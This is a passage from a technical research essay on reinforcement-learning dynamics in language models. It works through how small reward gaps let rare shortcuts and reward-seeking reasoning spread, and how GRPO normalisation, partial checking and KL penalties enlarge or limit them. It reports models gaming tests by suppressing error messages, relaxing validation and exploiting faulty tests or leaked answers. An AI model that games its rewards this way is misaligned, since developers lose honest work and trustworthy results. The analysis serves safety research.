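The sign of the advantage shows which way p changes, but not how fast. The speed is easier to describe with the log-odds of p, z = log(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 0.001 has log-odds of about −6.9, and a probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0. Adding 1 to the log-odds always multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

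### The replicator rule

Evolutionary game theory has a standard equation, the replicator dynamics, for a population in which successful types multiply. Each type's share grows in proportion to its current size and to how far its payoff exceeds the average. For behaviour S, this gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p\,\big((r_0 + \Delta) - (r_0 + p\Delta)\big) = \Delta\,p(1-p)$$

A small change in p changes the log-odds by that amount divided by p(1 − p), so these factors cancel. If each update has step size η, the log-odds rise by the same amount every time:

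$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \eta\Delta$$

The link between this equation and learning is older than language models. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, studied a version of a learning model that the psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller proposed in the 1950s. In the simplest rule of this type, a learner tries an action, receives a payoff, and shifts its probabilities partway towards that action, moving them further if the payoff was larger. They proved that their version follows the replicator dynamics in the limit of continuous time.

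That learner adjusts its probabilities directly, whereas training a neural network adjusts weights, which then determine the probabilities. To get the replicator rule, the training has to use a natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities rather than the weights. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) introduces an algorithm that brings the replicator rule to neural networks. The paper proves that the algorithm amounts to using a natural gradient only at the network's last stage, where scores become probabilities, and an ordinary gradient everywhere else.

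### The policy-gradient rule

An ordinary policy gradient changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the average reward. If the log-odds z are themselves the parameter, that effect is the derivative of r₀ + pΔ with respect to z, which is Δp(1 − p). The update becomes

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \eta\Delta\,p(1-p)$$

The only difference from the replicator rule is the factor p(1 − p), which is tiny when S is rare.

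Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, analyse the usual version of this rule. Each behaviour a has its own score θ(a), called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities π(a). One update is

$$\theta(a) \leftarrow \theta(a) + \eta\,\pi(a)\,\big(r(a) - \bar r\big)$$

With two behaviours, the logit of S rises by ηΔp(1 − p) and the other logit falls by the same amount. The log-odds are the difference between the two logits, so they rise twice as fast as with a single parameter. This halves the number of updates but doesn't change how that number depends on p. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives the same rule for a language model's tokens, in which a token's logit changes by the step size times its probability times its advantage.

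### From one in a thousand to one in two

Take Δ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, and suppose that S starts at p = 0.001. Under the replicator rule the log-odds have to rise by 6.9 in steps of 0.001, which takes about 6,900 updates. Under the policy-gradient rule with a single parameter, adding up the steps gives

$$T \approx \frac{1}{\eta\Delta}\left(\frac{1-p_0}{p_0} - \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + 2\log\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right) \approx \frac{999 + 13.8}{0.001}$$

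where p₀ is the starting probability. That is about a million updates.

| S reaches a probability of | Replicator rule | Policy-gradient rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 690 updates | 501,000 updates |
| 0.01 | 2,300 | 905,000 |
| 0.1 | 4,700 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 6,900 | 1,013,000 |

Under the policy-gradient rule, S takes half of the total time to rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent and almost 90 per cent of it to reach 1 per cent, so anyone measuring S during most of the run would conclude that it wasn't changing. The rise from 10 to 50 per cent takes only about 13,000 updates.

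The log-odds hardly move because the language model rarely produces S. When p = 0.001, on average one episode in a batch of 1,000 shows S. That episode has the same weight in the update as any other, so the batch contains very little information about S.

A learner of the kind Börgers and Sarin studied also tries S only once in a thousand attempts, but it compensates with a much larger change each time. A success might raise the probability of S by one percentage point, from 0.001 to 0.011. Successes of the other behaviour then reverse most of that increase, leaving on average the effect of Δ. A softmax policy that adds a comparable 0.01 to the log-odds after a success raises the probability only from 0.001 to 0.00101.

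The larger changes increase the variance of the updates. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that when updates come from sampled actions, the replicator version has to divide each action's contribution by its probability, while in the ordinary policy gradient this division cancels out. At p = 0.001, an episode with S therefore counts a thousand times as much.

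Hennes and colleagues use a game of matching pennies to show how slowly a policy-gradient learner can adapt. The learner wins by matching its opponent, who plays heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the switch, the learner almost never plays tails, so it is slow to discover that tails now wins. A learner that follows the replicator rule adapts much faster. The delay can be far worse in problems with many consecutive decisions. According to *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), policy gradient needs exponentially many updates or more to solve some of these problems, intuitively because the best action's probability gets close to zero.

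### Comparing the rules with real runs

DeepSeek's R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps. With the numbers above, S would pass 50 per cent within that many steps under the replicator rule, but would rise only from 0.1 to 0.101 per cent under the policy-gradient rule.

This comparison is only as accurate as the assumed value of η. Here η measures how far an update moves the log-odds of one behaviour, so it depends on the network, the optimiser and how strongly the weights affect the behaviour, as well as on the learning rate that developers publish. If the true value were 100 times higher, even the policy-gradient rule would need only about 10,000 updates.

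Ratios between cases avoid the problem because η cancels. From the same starting point, a gap of 0.01 takes a hundred times as long as a gap of 1 to produce the same shift in behavior under either rule. A run just long enough to teach a rare method that turns failure into success would therefore make an equally rare shortcut worth 0.01 only slightly more common.

A head start changes this much more under the policy-gradient rule than under the replicator rule. Starting S at 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent reduces the time to reach 50 per cent by a factor of about three under the replicator rule and 76 under the policy-gradient rule. Under the policy-gradient rule, a gap of 0.01 with a 10 per cent start therefore reaches 50 per cent about as fast as a gap of 0.76 with a 0.1 per cent start. If that rule is roughly right for language models, what a model learns before RL strongly affects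 how quickly a small gap takes effect. A language model that has learned a shortcut by imitating another model could start with such an advantage.

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* makes a similar point with a different simplified model. It describes a rich-get-richer pattern, in which the solution RL finds can depend heavily on the strategies the language model initially tries.

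### When the gap outweighs luck

So far each update has used exact averages, but real updates use a limited number of episodes, and luck affects their rewards. For example, a careful solution can fail because of a typing error. Let σ be the standard deviation in reward among attempts at the same task due to factors unrelated to S. If the reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1, σ is 0.5.

Let b be 1 if an episode shows S and 0 if it doesn't. Under the policy-gradient rule, an episode with reward r contributes (r − r̄)(b − p) to the change in the log-odds, multiplied by the step size. On average this comes to Δp(1 − p), which is the push from the gap. The luck in the rewards gives each contribution a standard deviation of about σ√(p(1 − p)). Over N episodes, the push adds up in full while the lucky and unlucky results partly cancel:

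$$\text{push} = N\Delta\,p(1-p), \qquad \text{drift} \approx \sigma\sqrt{N\,p(1-p)}$$

The push is larger than the typical drift when

$$N > \frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2\,p(1-p)}$$

The step size multiplies both quantities, so the threshold is the same for any learning rate. It is also the same for the replicator rule, which divides both by p(1 − p). The calculation assumes that p stays roughly constant while the episodes accumulate. Rearranged, it gives the smallest gap that training can act on with N episodes:

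$$\Delta_{\min} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N\,p(1-p)}}$$

The next table applies this to three published runs, with σ = 0.5.

| Run | Episodes | Smallest gap at p = 0.001 | At p = 0.01 | At p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 46,080 | 0.074 | 0.023 | 0.0047 |
| MiMo-V2.6, each version | 752,640 | 0.018 | 0.0058 | 0.0012 |
| ScaleRL, 8B model | 5.7 million | 0.0066 | 0.0021 | 0.0004 |

Even at the threshold, where the push equals the typical drift, S has about a 16 per cent chance of moving in the wrong direction. With four times as many episodes, the chance falls to about 2 per cent.

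For behaviour that occurs in 1 per cent of episodes, a gap of 0.02 is slightly too small to stand out from luck in a run of Phi-4-reasoning's size. In a run as large as ScaleRL's, the push from that gap is more than nine times the typical drift. A gap a thousand times smaller, 0.00002, would need about 63 billion episodes to stand out, roughly 11,000 times as many as ScaleRL had. Under Cotra's argument about imperfect rewards, both gaps push behaviour in the same direction, but no published run has had enough episodes for the smaller one to stand out.

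Halving the smallest gap takes four times as many episodes, because the gap is inversely proportional to the square root of N. If compute keeps growing fourfold a year and developers use all of it to run more episodes, with the same length and compute per episode, the smallest gap halves each year. If they use it for longer episodes instead, N stays the same, and so does the smallest gap unless the longer tasks change Δ.

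### Direction and distance

A run can have enough episodes to determine the direction of change without moving the language model very far. With Δ = 0.01 and p = 0.01, the push overtakes the drift after about 250,000 episodes, or roughly 490 updates at R1-Zero's 512 episodes per update. With η = 0.1, the push over those updates would raise S from 1 to 1.6 per cent under the replicator rule, but only to 1.005 per cent under the policy-gradient rule. A higher learning rate would move the model further but also increase the drift.

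MiMo-V2.6's large batches left it only 30 updates, which can do little to a rare behaviour unless each one is very large.

The noise formula also assumes that luck affects the rewards in the same way on every task. This isn't true of the faulty rounding tests, which only the shortcut passes, so the shortcut has a positive advantage every time it appears. If 2 per cent of tasks are faulty and the language model tries the shortcut in 1 per cent of its attempts at them, the shortcut appears about once in 5,000 episodes, and that one appearance pushes the model towards using it more. The formula would require about 63,000 episodes for the same average gap of 0.02.

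A gap concentrated in a few tasks is therefore easier for training to act on than one spread over all of them, provided the behaviour is also confined to those few tasks. But if the language model has a general habit of thinking about the grader, and shows it on sound tasks too, luck on those sound tasks affects the habit's average advantage, and the higher threshold is the better guide.

### More than two behaviours

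For simplicity, the two-behaviour model assumes that behaviour S is either present or absent, that Δ never changes, and that tasks don't influence one another. It also uses plain gradient steps, without the advantage normalisation or the penalties for moving away from the starting model that many algorithms use.

Adding a third behaviour can change the outcome. Mei and colleagues give an example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, which could stand for a shortcut, an honest solution and a failed attempt. Suppose the language model initially takes the shortcut in 1 per cent of episodes, solves the task honestly in 5 per cent and fails in the other 94. Both successful behaviours earn far more than the average reward of about 0.15. Under the policy-gradient rule, the honest solution's logit at first rises more than four times as fast as the shortcut's, because the model produces the honest solution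 five times as often. The shortcut therefore becomes rarer relative to the honest solution, even though it earns more. If the two starting shares are swapped, training reaches the shortcut quickly.

Under the replicator rule, the shortcut would gain on the honest solution from the first update, at a constant rate set by the gap of 0.1. Under the policy-gradient rule, the shortcut can fall far behind before it recovers. Mei and colleagues prove that this rule always converges to the best behaviour. After t updates with a suitable step size, the average reward is at most 1/(c²t) below its maximum, where c is the lowest probability that the best behaviour ever has. If c is 0.001, this guarantees a shortfall below 0.01 only after 100 million updates. The actual time may be much shorter, since this is an upper bound, but the guarantee is weak for a rare behaviour.

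The higher-scoring policy does not necessarily win in a run of limited length. If an honest method is common at the start and a shortcut that gets slightly more reward is rare, the honest method can become dominant first, and the shortcut may never catch up. This does not apply if the shortcut is the more common of the two when RL begins.

### Do language models follow either rule?

Both rules treat S as a single unit, so reinforcing one episode with S makes other episodes with S more likely. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, tested an assumption of this kind on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model. They calculated how much a slight update towards one solution of a maths problem would change the probability of another. Solutions that used the same method reinforced each other much more strongly than solutions that used different methods, which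 had weak or negative effects on each other. This suggests that a solution method behaves roughly as a unit, but the experiment didn't test whether a habit such as thinking about the grader does too.

Huang and colleagues also derive an equation for how the probability of an episode changes during RL, and describe it as similar to the replicator dynamics. With noise and some correction factors left out, it is

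$$\Delta \log \pi(i) \approx \eta \sum_j \pi(j)\,K_{ij}\,A_j$$

where K_ij measures how strongly an update towards episode j affects episode i, and A_j is the advantage of episode j. The resemblance to the replicator rule can mislead, because the sum weights every episode j by how often the language model produces it. Applied to two behaviours with a single log-odds parameter, the equation gives growth of ηΔp(1 − p), which is the policy-gradient rule.

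Under the equation, S can avoid the slow start if K_ij is positive between S and a common behaviour that also earns high reward. S then becomes more likely even when the language model hardly ever produces it. For example, rewarding a language model for reading test files while debugging might make it more likely to read them for expected answers. In that case, p = 0.001 would not reliably indicate how long S takes to spread.

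There is good evidence that updates carry over between tasks. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared RL runs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base with repeated sampling from the same models before RL. The RL runs solved more questions at first but ended up solving fewer than sampling did with the same number of attempts. This should never happen if training on each question affects only that question. Answers also became less varied on questions the models had never solved. Those questions produced no successes to learn from, so the change must have come from training on others.

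Wen and colleagues looked for the predicted growth of sound reasoning in an RL run on Qwen2.5-32B, using another language model to judge whether the reasoning was sound. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the start of training, and the improvement carried over to unseen problems within 20 steps of 16 gradient updates each. This share can rise because sound reasoning becomes more common or because it becomes more likely, relative to unsound reasoning, to lead to a correct answer. The result therefore supports the prediction that training favors sound reasoning, but it can't distinguish between the two growth rules.

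After about 180 steps, the language model answered most of the easy training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. The two-behaviour model would predict this, because flawed reasoning often leads to the right answer on an easy question, which makes the gap α − β small.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) comes closest to testing the rules step by step. Entropy measures how widely a language model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and it falls when training makes likely tokens even more likely. The policy gradient and the natural gradient each imply a formula that predicts the change in entropy from how closely the tokens' advantages vary with their log-probabilities. The paper compared both formulas with the measured changes under several training settings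 and found only weak correlations.

It suggests the optimiser as a possible reason, because the formulas assume plain gradient steps and the training used a more complicated optimiser. The measurements also fluctuated a lot from one step to the next, and a rule that predicts single steps badly can still predict the trend over thousands of steps. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat either 6,900 or a million as a forecast.

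Language models sometimes converge on a few highly rewarded behaviours, as both rules predict. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) used RL to train a language model to propose research ideas, which software then tested. One task was to improve the training of nanoGPT, a small language model. By epoch 68, 119 of the 128 sampled ideas were to either swap the type of normalisation layer or average saved versions of the weights. Both of these simple changes could reliably earn a positive reward, and a modest idea that nearly always works can earn more on average than an ambitious one that usually fails.

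Huang and colleagues argue that such narrowing is built into common RL algorithms. They prove, under assumptions that include conditions on step size and episode length, that training is very likely to concentrate almost all the probability for a given question on one strategy. They connect this result with sudden drops in accuracy they observed late in training on Qwen and Phi models. Their theorem doesn't require a minimum reward gap, so when two strategies earn almost the same reward, drift may determine which one remains. If a shortcut became dominant through drift, that would not be evidence that Δ had been large enough to matter.

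A more direct test would follow one behaviour with a known gap. *Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes such experiments for reward-seeking reasoning. It divides episodes into those that are reward-seeking and those that aren't, and describes their growth with equations like the replicator dynamics, but also lets the language model's skill at each approach improve during training. The author calls several of the assumptions unrealistic, including the strict division into two kinds of episode. The author also doesn't expect existing large runs to settle the question, because too many things change in them at once.

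The proposed experiments would start with tasks on which reasoning about reward is known to increase reward. Fine-tuning would first make this reasoning common enough for a small RL run to reinforce. Researchers could then vary the reward gap and test whether the reasoning spreads faster when the gap is larger. Repeating the run from several starting probabilities would show whether the growth follows the replicator rule or the policy-gradient rule. The log-odds rise linearly at the same slope from any starting probability under the replicator rule, while halving a small starting probability under the policy-gradient rule roughly doubles the time the reasoning takes to become dominant.

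## How training algorithms enlarge or shrink small reward differences

The growth calculations so far used the raw gap Δ, but most training algorithms transform the rewards before using them to update the weights. GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in its group. Other methods discard some groups, compare attempts that a test would score equally, or penalize the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. The same Δ of 0.02 can therefore change a model a lot under one algorithm and hardly at all under another.

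### Dividing by the spread

In GRPO, the advantage of episode i is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where r̄ is the group's mean reward and σ is the standard deviation of its rewards. If rewards are either 0 or 1 and a share q of the attempts pass, σ equals √(q(1−q)). It is 0.5 when half the attempts pass and about 0.1 when 99 per cent do.

Suppose a behaviour raises the chance of passing by Δ. Without division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, this raises an episode's expected advantage by about Δ. With the division and a very large group, it raises the advantage by Δ/√(q(1−q)), where q is the pass rate. This is 2Δ at q = 0.5 and about 10Δ at q = 0.99 or q = 0.01.

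A nearly solved task, however, leaves less room for a gap. If the model passes 99 per cent of the time, a rare behaviour can add at most 0.01 to the pass rate, which the division increases to 0.1.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that GRPO with large groups in effect maximises the average of 2 arcsin √q over the tasks, where q is the pass rate on a task, rather than the average pass rate itself. This curve is steepest where q is close to 0 or 1. The best policy for a single task is the same under either objective, because the curve rises whenever q does, but when there are many tasks the curve changes which ones count most during training. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer it to the pass rate.

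### Groups of sixteen

Groups are small in practice, so a group from an easy task often contains no failures. With 16 attempts at q = 0.99, the chance that all pass is 0.99¹⁶, or 85 per cent. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call a group "silent" when all its rewards are equal, since every advantage is then zero.

A formula from Davis and Recht gives the exact factor for a finite group. Take one attempt, and suppose that s of the other 15 pass. If this attempt also passes, its advantage is √((15−s)/(s+1)). If it fails, its advantage is −√(s/(16−s)). The difference between the two is the value of a pass, and the factor is the average of that value over all possible s:

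$$c(q) = \sum_{s=0}^{15} \binom{15}{s} q^s (1-q)^{15-s} \left[\sqrt{\frac{15-s}{s+1}} + \sqrt{\frac{s}{16-s}}\,\right]$$

At q = 0.99 the terms are as follows.

| Other attempts that pass | Probability | Value of a pass | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.860 | 3.87 | 3.33 |
| 14 | 0.130 | 2.90 | 0.38 |
| 13 or fewer | 0.010 | 2.4 | 0.02 |
| Total | 1 | | 3.73 |

The gap therefore becomes 3.7Δ instead of 10Δ. Nearly all of the 3.7Δ comes from the rare groups in which one attempt fails and gets an advantage of −3.87. The factor multiplying Δ can't exceed √15, or about 3.9, however close q is to 1.

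DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, replaces silent groups, in which every episode gets the same reward, and divides the advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. At a pass rate of q = 0.99, only 14.9 per cent of groups survive, so the factor per trained episode is 3.73/0.149, or about 25. Xiaomi also replaced silent groups for *MiMo-V2.6*, but its report gives the advantage as the reward minus the group mean, with no division. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that without division, the expected update for groups of 16 is 15/16, or 0.94, of the pass-rate gradient. Replacing silent groups then raises the factor at q = 0.99 from 0.94 to 6.3.

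| Advantage, with groups of 16 unless stated | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 | q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not divided | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Not divided, silent groups replaced | 0.94 | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| Divided | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Divided, very large group | 2.0 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Divided, silent groups replaced | 1.9 | 3.5 | 25 |

Differences along a row matter more than differences between rows. Common optimisers such as Adam and Muon rescale the gradient before applying it, so multiplying every advantage in a batch by the same number has little effect. With division and replacement, a gap on a task at q = 0.99 counts 13 times as much as an equal gap at q = 0.5, compared with about twice as much with division alone.

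The two replacement rows assume that the new groups come from tasks of the same difficulty. If half the tasks had q = 0.5 and half had q = 0.99, almost every group from the harder half would survive, and the easier half would fill only 13 per cent of the batch. Replacement would then strengthen the push from each gap by a factor of 1.7 instead of 6.7. Xiaomi's software samples from each task source until that source has filled its planned share, so the factor for a source full of nearly solved tasks would be closer to 6.7.

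Replacement doesn't extract more information from each attempt. At q = 0.99, the model has to generate nearly seven groups for each one it trains on. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) also shows that keeping only mixed groups distorts the estimated advantages, and that dividing by the spread rescales this distortion without removing it. Before division, a passing attempt at q = 0.99 has a true advantage of 0.01, but its estimated advantage averages 0.067 in mixed groups.

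### Which tasks count for more

Because the factor depends on the pass rate, division by the spread can even reverse the sign of an average gap. Suppose that a habit of reading the test file first adds 0.01 to the pass rate on tasks at q = 0.99 but costs 0.015 on tasks at q = 0.5, and that the two kinds are equally common. On average the habit loses 0.0025 per episode, and training on undivided advantages would discourage it. With division and groups of 16, its average effect on the advantage is

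$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(3.73 \times 0.01 - 1.93 \times 0.015) \approx +0.004$$

so training would encourage it.

The division also enlarges reward gaps caused by faulty tests. In the earlier rounding example, honest solutions to a faulty task always fail, so the task looks like a very hard one. If 1 per cent of attempts use the shortcut, q is 0.01 and the factor is again 3.7. The average gap of 0.02 then has the effect of a gap of 0.075 with the division and 0.019 without it.

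Bay and Yearick estimated this effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems with recorded solve rates. Dividing by the spread of rewards within each group raised the share of the total gradient that comes from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9 to 24.7 per cent. With eight attempts per group, 44 per cent of groups would contribute no gradient because all their attempts would receive the same reward. In simulated training on 6,000 artificial tasks, GRPO made progress on the hardest ones, while Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, stalled. The division is useful when those tasks are difficult but sound, but it also reinforces shortcuts when they are the only successful attempts.

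### Near-ties and very large penalties

With pass-or-fail rewards, the smallest nonzero difference between two attempts is 1. Graders that give partial marks can produce much smaller differences, and dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges them with no fixed limit. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. After the division, the best attempt in each group has an advantage of 1.22. The paper also reports a diagnostic run in which training with a fixed multiplier instead of the division improved faster and reached a higher peak.

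A length penalty creates near-ties of this kind. In the earlier example, a hundred tokens of thought about the grader lowered a successful episode's reward by 0.0002. If the other 15 attempts also passed and had no length penalty, dividing by σ would turn that 0.0002 into an advantage of −3.87, the same as for the only failure in a group. (GRPO adds a small constant to σ, which prevents this only for differences that are tiny compared with the constant.) In practice the other attempts would differ in length too. If their penalties had a standard deviation of 0.02, the same hundred tokens would lower the advantage by 0.01, which is still fifty times the raw difference.

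Dividing by the standard deviation also shrinks very large differences, which can stop penalties for shortcuts from working. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) considers a developer who can check only some episodes because the reliable verifier is resource-intensive. Developers commonly compensate by dividing the penalty for each caught shortcut by the probability of a check. But in a group of K attempts, no normalised advantage can fall below −(K−1)/√K, which is −3.75 for K = 16 under the paper's definition of the standard deviation. If one attempt is caught, even an extremely large penalty gives it an advantage of only about −3.75. Every other attempt gets about +0.25, including any unchecked attempts that used shortcuts.

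The paper works through an example group of four shortcuts and four failures. The shortcuts' total advantage, divided by the group size, is +0.468 without checks and −0.468 if the verifier checks everything. With partial checks and enlarged penalties it is +0.016, so training barely encourages the shortcut but does not discourage it. The paper shows that correcting after normalisation, by scaling up the change in a whole checked group's advantages, avoids the bias.

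### The comparison in ScaleRL

In their RL scaling experiments, Khatri and colleagues compared dividing reward differences by the spread within each group, dividing them by the spread across the whole batch, and not dividing them. All three performed similarly. They chose the batch version for ScaleRL because it was slightly better and, in their view, theoretically sound. It applies the same divisor to every task, so it doesn't give easy and hard tasks extra weight. A later run of the full recipe with group-level division, which used 16,000 GPU-hours, reached a similar performance ceiling.

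The performance measure was the average pass rate on 1,000 held-out maths problems. Two models can reach the same pass rate in different ways, so the result doesn't show that the three choices produce the same habits. The error margin on the ceiling was also 0.02. If the rounding shortcut had taken over completely under one method and never appeared under another, the resulting 0.02 difference in pass rate could have been mistaken for noise. To test how normalisation affects reward-seeking, researchers would have to count the behaviour directly.

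### Grading that compares passing solutions

Tests give the same reward to an elegant fix and a clumsy one if both pass. Xiaomi's groupwise grading for MiMo-V2.6 distinguishes between such fixes in two ways, each used on different coding tasks.

For some tasks with high pass rates, an agent studies several attempts before training and writes criteria for the quality of the solution and of the work that led to it. During training, another agent scores each attempt on these criteria, and the reward is

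$$R = R^{\text{test}} \times S^{\text{sol}} \times S^{\text{beh}}$$

where the test result is 0 or 1. A failed attempt still gets nothing. Two passing attempts whose quality scores multiply to 0.9 and 0.8 now differ by 0.1, so even a group in which everything passes can affect the model.

For the remaining coding tasks, Xiaomi uses the comparison described earlier, which shifts advantage from the poorer passing solutions to the better ones. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026), which describes this method on its own, has the grader read the failed attempts as well and run its own checks. The total positive advantage stays constant:

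$$A'_i = \lambda f_i A_i, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sum_j A_j}{\sum_j f_j A_j}$$

The sums cover passing attempts only, and f is a quality factor of at most 1. Suppose that 8 of 16 attempts pass, so each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.5, and the grader gives four of them f = 1 and the other four f = 0.5. Then λ is 4/3, and the advantages become 0.67 and 0.33. The grader has created a gap of 0.33 between two kinds of solution that had equal advantages under the tests alone.

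This gap shrinks as the task gets easier, because the total positive advantage depends on the number of failures. With 15 passes, eight of them good and seven poor, the gap is only 0.04. The method doesn't apply to groups where every attempt passes. Xiaomi also caps λ.

The new gaps reflect code quality only as accurately as the grader judges it. The grader scores patches on whether they take a suitable approach, make precise and minimal changes, avoid side effects, and fit the project's conventions. A model that learned to make its patches look modest and conventional could earn more reward without writing better code. On these tasks, it could do so in every mixed group instead of only on the 2 per cent of tasks with faulty tests.

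The same process can remove a reward gap created by a shortcut. If the grader confirms that an attempt relied on a leaked answer, Xiaomi sets its reward to zero before calculating the advantages. If two of the eight passing attempts had copied a published fix, their advantage would fall from +0.5 to −0.375, while that of the six honest solutions would rise to +0.625. Shortcuts that the grader doesn't confirm keep their reward and also benefit from the lower group average.

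Xiaomi's audits suggest that the grading changed models' behaviour. Without it, models under pressure to pass tests increasingly suppressed error messages, relaxed validation checks and changed settings specifically for the evaluation. Models trained with it tended to write smaller patches that kept to the task. Xiaomi gives no counts for this comparison, but it is more relevant to small reward gaps than a pass rate, because models can use these workarounds to pass without doing the job properly.

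### The KL penalty

None of these methods limits how far a steady gap can eventually move a model. A KL penalty does. It subtracts from the training objective a charge for differing from a reference model, usually the one at the start of RL:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

KL divergence measures how much the model's probabilities π differ from the reference probabilities, and β sets the price. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the effect for two classes of behaviour. The penalty changes the probability p of behaviour S at a rate of −βp(1−p)(z − z_ref), where z is the log-odds of S and z_ref is its starting value. A reward gap pushes the other way at a rate of Δp(1−p). The two balance when

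$$z - z_{\text{ref}} = \frac{\Delta}{\beta}$$

At that point, training has multiplied the starting odds of S by exp(Δ/β). More episodes bring the model closer to this balance but not past it. A behaviour that starts at odds of 1 to 999 reaches even odds only if Δ is at least β × ln 999, or about 6.9β. If Δ is 0.02, β must therefore be no more than about 0.0029.

| β | Starting odds multiplied by | Final share of S, from 0.1% |
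|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.12% |
| 0.01 | 7.4 | 0.73% |
| 0.003 | 790 | 44% |
| 0.001 | 490 million | Nearly 100% |

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proves that when a model is trained using GRPO with a KL penalty and pass-or-fail rewards, its success rate converges to a fixed value that is always higher than the starting rate. This value depends on the starting rate and the strength of the penalty.

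*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that dividing rewards by their standard deviation also rescales a KL penalty if the penalty is part of the reward, but not if the algorithm adds it afterwards. In the second case, the division enlarges the reward gap without changing the penalty. At q = 0.99 with groups of 16, the reward gap needed for even odds therefore falls from 6.9β to about 1.9β, and to about 0.3β if the software also replaces groups in which every episode gets the same reward.

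The limit also holds only while the reference model stays the same. If developers replace it with the current model, the penalty applies only to further changes, and the gap can multiply the odds by exp(Δ/β) again. With Δ = 0.02 and β = 0.01, four full rounds would raise S from 0.1 per cent to 75 per cent, whereas a single round, however long, would raise it to no more than 0.73 per cent. Developers may do this unintentionally if they train in several RL stages and use the model from each stage as the reference for the next.

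### Training without the penalty

Many developers have weakened or dropped the KL penalty. Khatri and colleagues omit it, as did two large training efforts, Mistral's Magistral and MiniMax-M1. Xiaomi's training objective for MiMo-V2.6 also lacks it. DeepSeek kept the penalty for *DeepSeek-V3.2* but varied its strength by subject, and found that a weak penalty or none at all could give better results in mathematics. On those tasks, the limit exp(Δ/β) is either very high or absent.

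The remaining limits mostly apply to single updates. With standard GRPO's common clipping setting of 0.2, a token in a successful episode stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20 per cent since the model generated it. The updated model generates the next batch, so the next rise is measured from the new probability. If a single token decided whether the model took a shortcut, 35 rises of 20 per cent would be enough to take the shortcut's probability from 0.1 per cent to over 50 per cent. Xiaomi's initial limit allows a fivefold rise, so four rises would be enough.

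Clipping offers little protection against a small reward gap over thousands of updates. Xiaomi adjusts its clipping limits during training to keep the model's choice of tokens from becoming too narrow or too random, but this adjustment responds to overall variety, not to any particular behaviour. DeepSeek leaves out failed episodes if the current model has moved too far from the version that generated them, but it keeps successful ones, including any that succeeded through a shortcut.

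Without a KL penalty, how far training moves a model depends mainly on the learning rate, the number of updates, and how long the tasks keep producing groups with mixed results. The effect of a 0.02 reward gap then has no fixed limit, and the growth rates from the two-behaviour model apply until the run ends.

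## How longer tasks turn small per-step differences into larger gaps

The calculations so far treated the reward gap Δ as fixed. In an episode with hundreds of steps, Δ results from many smaller differences, so it depends on the number of steps, H. How Δ changes with H depends on how a behaviour earns its extra reward.

Some behaviours help a little at every step. An agent that rereads each edit before moving on, for example, may make slightly fewer mistakes throughout. This produces a per-step gap. A one-off gap comes from something the agent does once per episode, such as writing its final answer in the form the grader prefers. An opportunity gap depends on a lucky find, such as a file that contains the expected answers. If each step turns up such a file with probability a, the chance of at least one find in H steps is

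$$1-(1-a)^H$$

This is close to aH while aH is small, and it approaches 1 in very long episodes.

### Two mistakes in ten thousand steps

Suppose a single fatal mistake makes an episode fail. One agent makes a fatal mistake in 0.10 per cent of its steps and another in 0.12 per cent. If mistakes are independent, the agents succeed in an episode of H steps with probability 0.999^H and 0.9988^H. The table compares the resulting per-step gap with a one-off gap of 0.02 and an opportunity gap. For the opportunity gap, each step has a 0.01 per cent chance of finding something that guarantees a pass, and the agent otherwise makes fatal mistakes at the 0.10 per cent rate.

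| Steps | Success at 0.10% | Success at 0.12% | Per-step gap | One-off gap | Opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.00001 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 88.7% | 0.018 | 0.02 | 0.0009 |
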